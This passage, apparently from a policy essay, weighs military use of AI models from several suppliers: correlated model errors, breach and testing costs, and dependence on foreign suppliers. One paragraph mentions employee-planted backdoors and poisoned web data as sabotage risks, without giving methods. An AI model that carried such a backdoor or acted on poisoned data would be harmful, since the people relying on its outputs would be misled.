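| 50% | 503 | 500 |

When a tenth of failures are shared, adding a third model reduces joint failures by only about 7%. Halving the shared portion to 5% would reduce joint failures by about 45% with two models. A military that already has two suppliers may therefore gain more by putting them on different clouds than by adding a third supplier.

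### How often different models make the same mistakes

Experiments suggest that the shared portion can be large. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents write 48 versions of a program from the specification for a missile-interceptor launch system. They varied the agents, models and programming languages, then ran each version on a million random inputs. A single version failed on 387 inputs on average. With majority voting among groups of three versions, the average fell to 131.

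Voting removed about two-thirds of the failures, but if the failures had been independent, groups of three would have averaged less than one failure. By the calculation above, roughly a third of the failures behaved as if they had a common cause. Some versions probably came from the same model, so that share might be lower among models from different companies.

Ron and colleagues traced many of the joint failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Buying from another supplier would not fix the specification, and a badly worded order could mislead several military models in the same way. Counting joint failures also doesn't show why they happened. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) therefore examines the faults manually as well, since failures that look different can have the same root cause.

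*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of companies' models. It examines 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, focusing on cases where two models were both wrong. Each question had three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would pick the same one a third of the time. The real pairs did so 60% of the time. On another set of questions, answered by 349 models, pairs that were both wrong gave the same answer 42% of the time, against 13% for random guesses.

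Choosing models from different companies only slightly reduced the overlap in their mistakes. Among the 71 models, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by about two percentage points. Agreement rose by more than 13 points when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. The Pentagon wants the most capable models from several companies, but the most capable models tend to make the most similar mistakes.

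One pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. A buyer who chose those two for diversity would have gained almost none.

These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both have failed. They don't measure how often both fail, so they can't be used directly in the common-cause formula. They matter most when a command uses one model to check another. If two models often give the same wrong answer, their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right.

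Forecasting is closer to intelligence work. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. The paper suggests shared web data, similar training methods and similar designs as possible causes. But unexpected events explain some of the correlation. They make every forecaster wrong in the same direction, so good human forecasters' errors would be correlated too.

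All these studies measured ordinary mistakes, mostly in models older than the ones now reaching military networks. Sabotage might follow a different pattern. A backdoor that an employee planted at one company would probably be absent from a rival's model, so a second supplier would protect well against that, but less well against poisoned web pages that both companies had collected.

### What each extra supplier costs

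Every supplier has staff, machines and subcontractors that an attacker can target. If each supplier has an independent 2% chance of a serious breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach is 2% with one supplier and almost 8% with four.

Whether several suppliers are safer than one depends on what the military is trying to protect. If four suppliers each hold the same secret, a breach at any of them can expose it, so adding suppliers makes a leak more likely. Adding suppliers improves continuity, because an operation can go on as long as one model still works. It improves accuracy only if the models make different mistakes and someone compares their answers.

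Using more suppliers also means more testing. If each supplier released a new version every two months, using one supplier would require six approvals a year and using four would require twenty-four. Each workflow also needs testing with every model that might run it. Security staff are already under pressure to approve models within 30 days, and if they have to test four in the time that one needs, they could easily do it badly.

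For an important task, two thoroughly tested suppliers are likely to be better than four that nobody has had time to examine. The second supplier's model should run in a different cloud and share as little training history as possible with the first. Staff should also practise switching between them, because a spare that nobody has used for a year may no longer work with the current data and software. For a minor task such as drafting leave forms, a command could do without a spare and accept the interruption.

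The Pentagon also narrowed its own options when it excluded a supplier that many of its users preferred. Contractors risk building a model into a product and then suddenly being unable to use it in Pentagon work because of a government decision. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that companies relying on Anthropic's models could face contract violations as well as disruption.

### Buying from another country's companies

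Armed forces outside the United States can also lose several suppliers at once if those suppliers share a home government. If an army buys from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, a single US government order could cut it off from all three. Gupta argues that states without their own chips, clouds and models therefore cannot escape dependence by buying from more companies. Chinese suppliers would not solve the problem, because Chinese law requires them to cooperate with China's security services.

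A supplier's decision can stop a military operation. In 2022, Ukrainian sea drones carrying explosives were heading for Russian naval vessels in Crimea when they lost their connection to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, and washed ashore. SpaceX's owner, Elon Musk, had decided not to activate Starlink in the area, and Ukraine could not make him. Governments can also intervene. This year the satellite imaging company Planet Labs withheld pictures of Iran and the surrounding war zone at the White House's request.

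Another country's law can also expose data. The US CLOUD Act lets American authorities compel American companies to hand over data that they store abroad. Keeping servers within the country is therefore not enough to protect data if an American company can still access them. Service can be similarly exposed, as when Microsoft acted against the Israeli unit, some of whose storage was in the Netherlands.

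An air-gapped foreign cloud gives more protection. The customer's own staff run it in the customer's own building, so the supplier could not turn it off remotely and would have much less to hand over to its own government. The customer still needs updates, spare parts and possibly new licences. If the supplier's government stopped these supplies, the system would become outdated over months, which would at least give the customer time to find a replacement.

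A country with a domestic model maker would not need a foreign company to train its models, but it would still depend on other foreign suppliers. Gupta points out that South Korea has committed $75 billion to domestic AI but trains its national models on Nvidia chips, and that American servers provide 90% of India's AI computing. She calls this kind of sovereignty an illusion. That is too strong, because some kinds of dependence are more urgent than others. After an export ban, a model hosted abroad could stop working the same day, while chips the country already owns would keep working.

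Gupta also wants contracts that forbid suppliers from withdrawing service during a conflict and require them to disclose important changes to a model. Such terms could deter a company from acting on its owner's opinions, as one did in Ukraine. They would do little against an order from the supplier's government, because the company would probably obey its own country's law and pay damages later.

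A smaller country could reasonably use the best foreign model for most work and keep a domestic or open-weight model on its own computers for operations that the supplier's government might oppose. The second model would probably be less capable, and the country would have to pay for staff and computers to run it even in years when nobody needed it. The country would also have to use it regularly enough to know which tasks it could take over.
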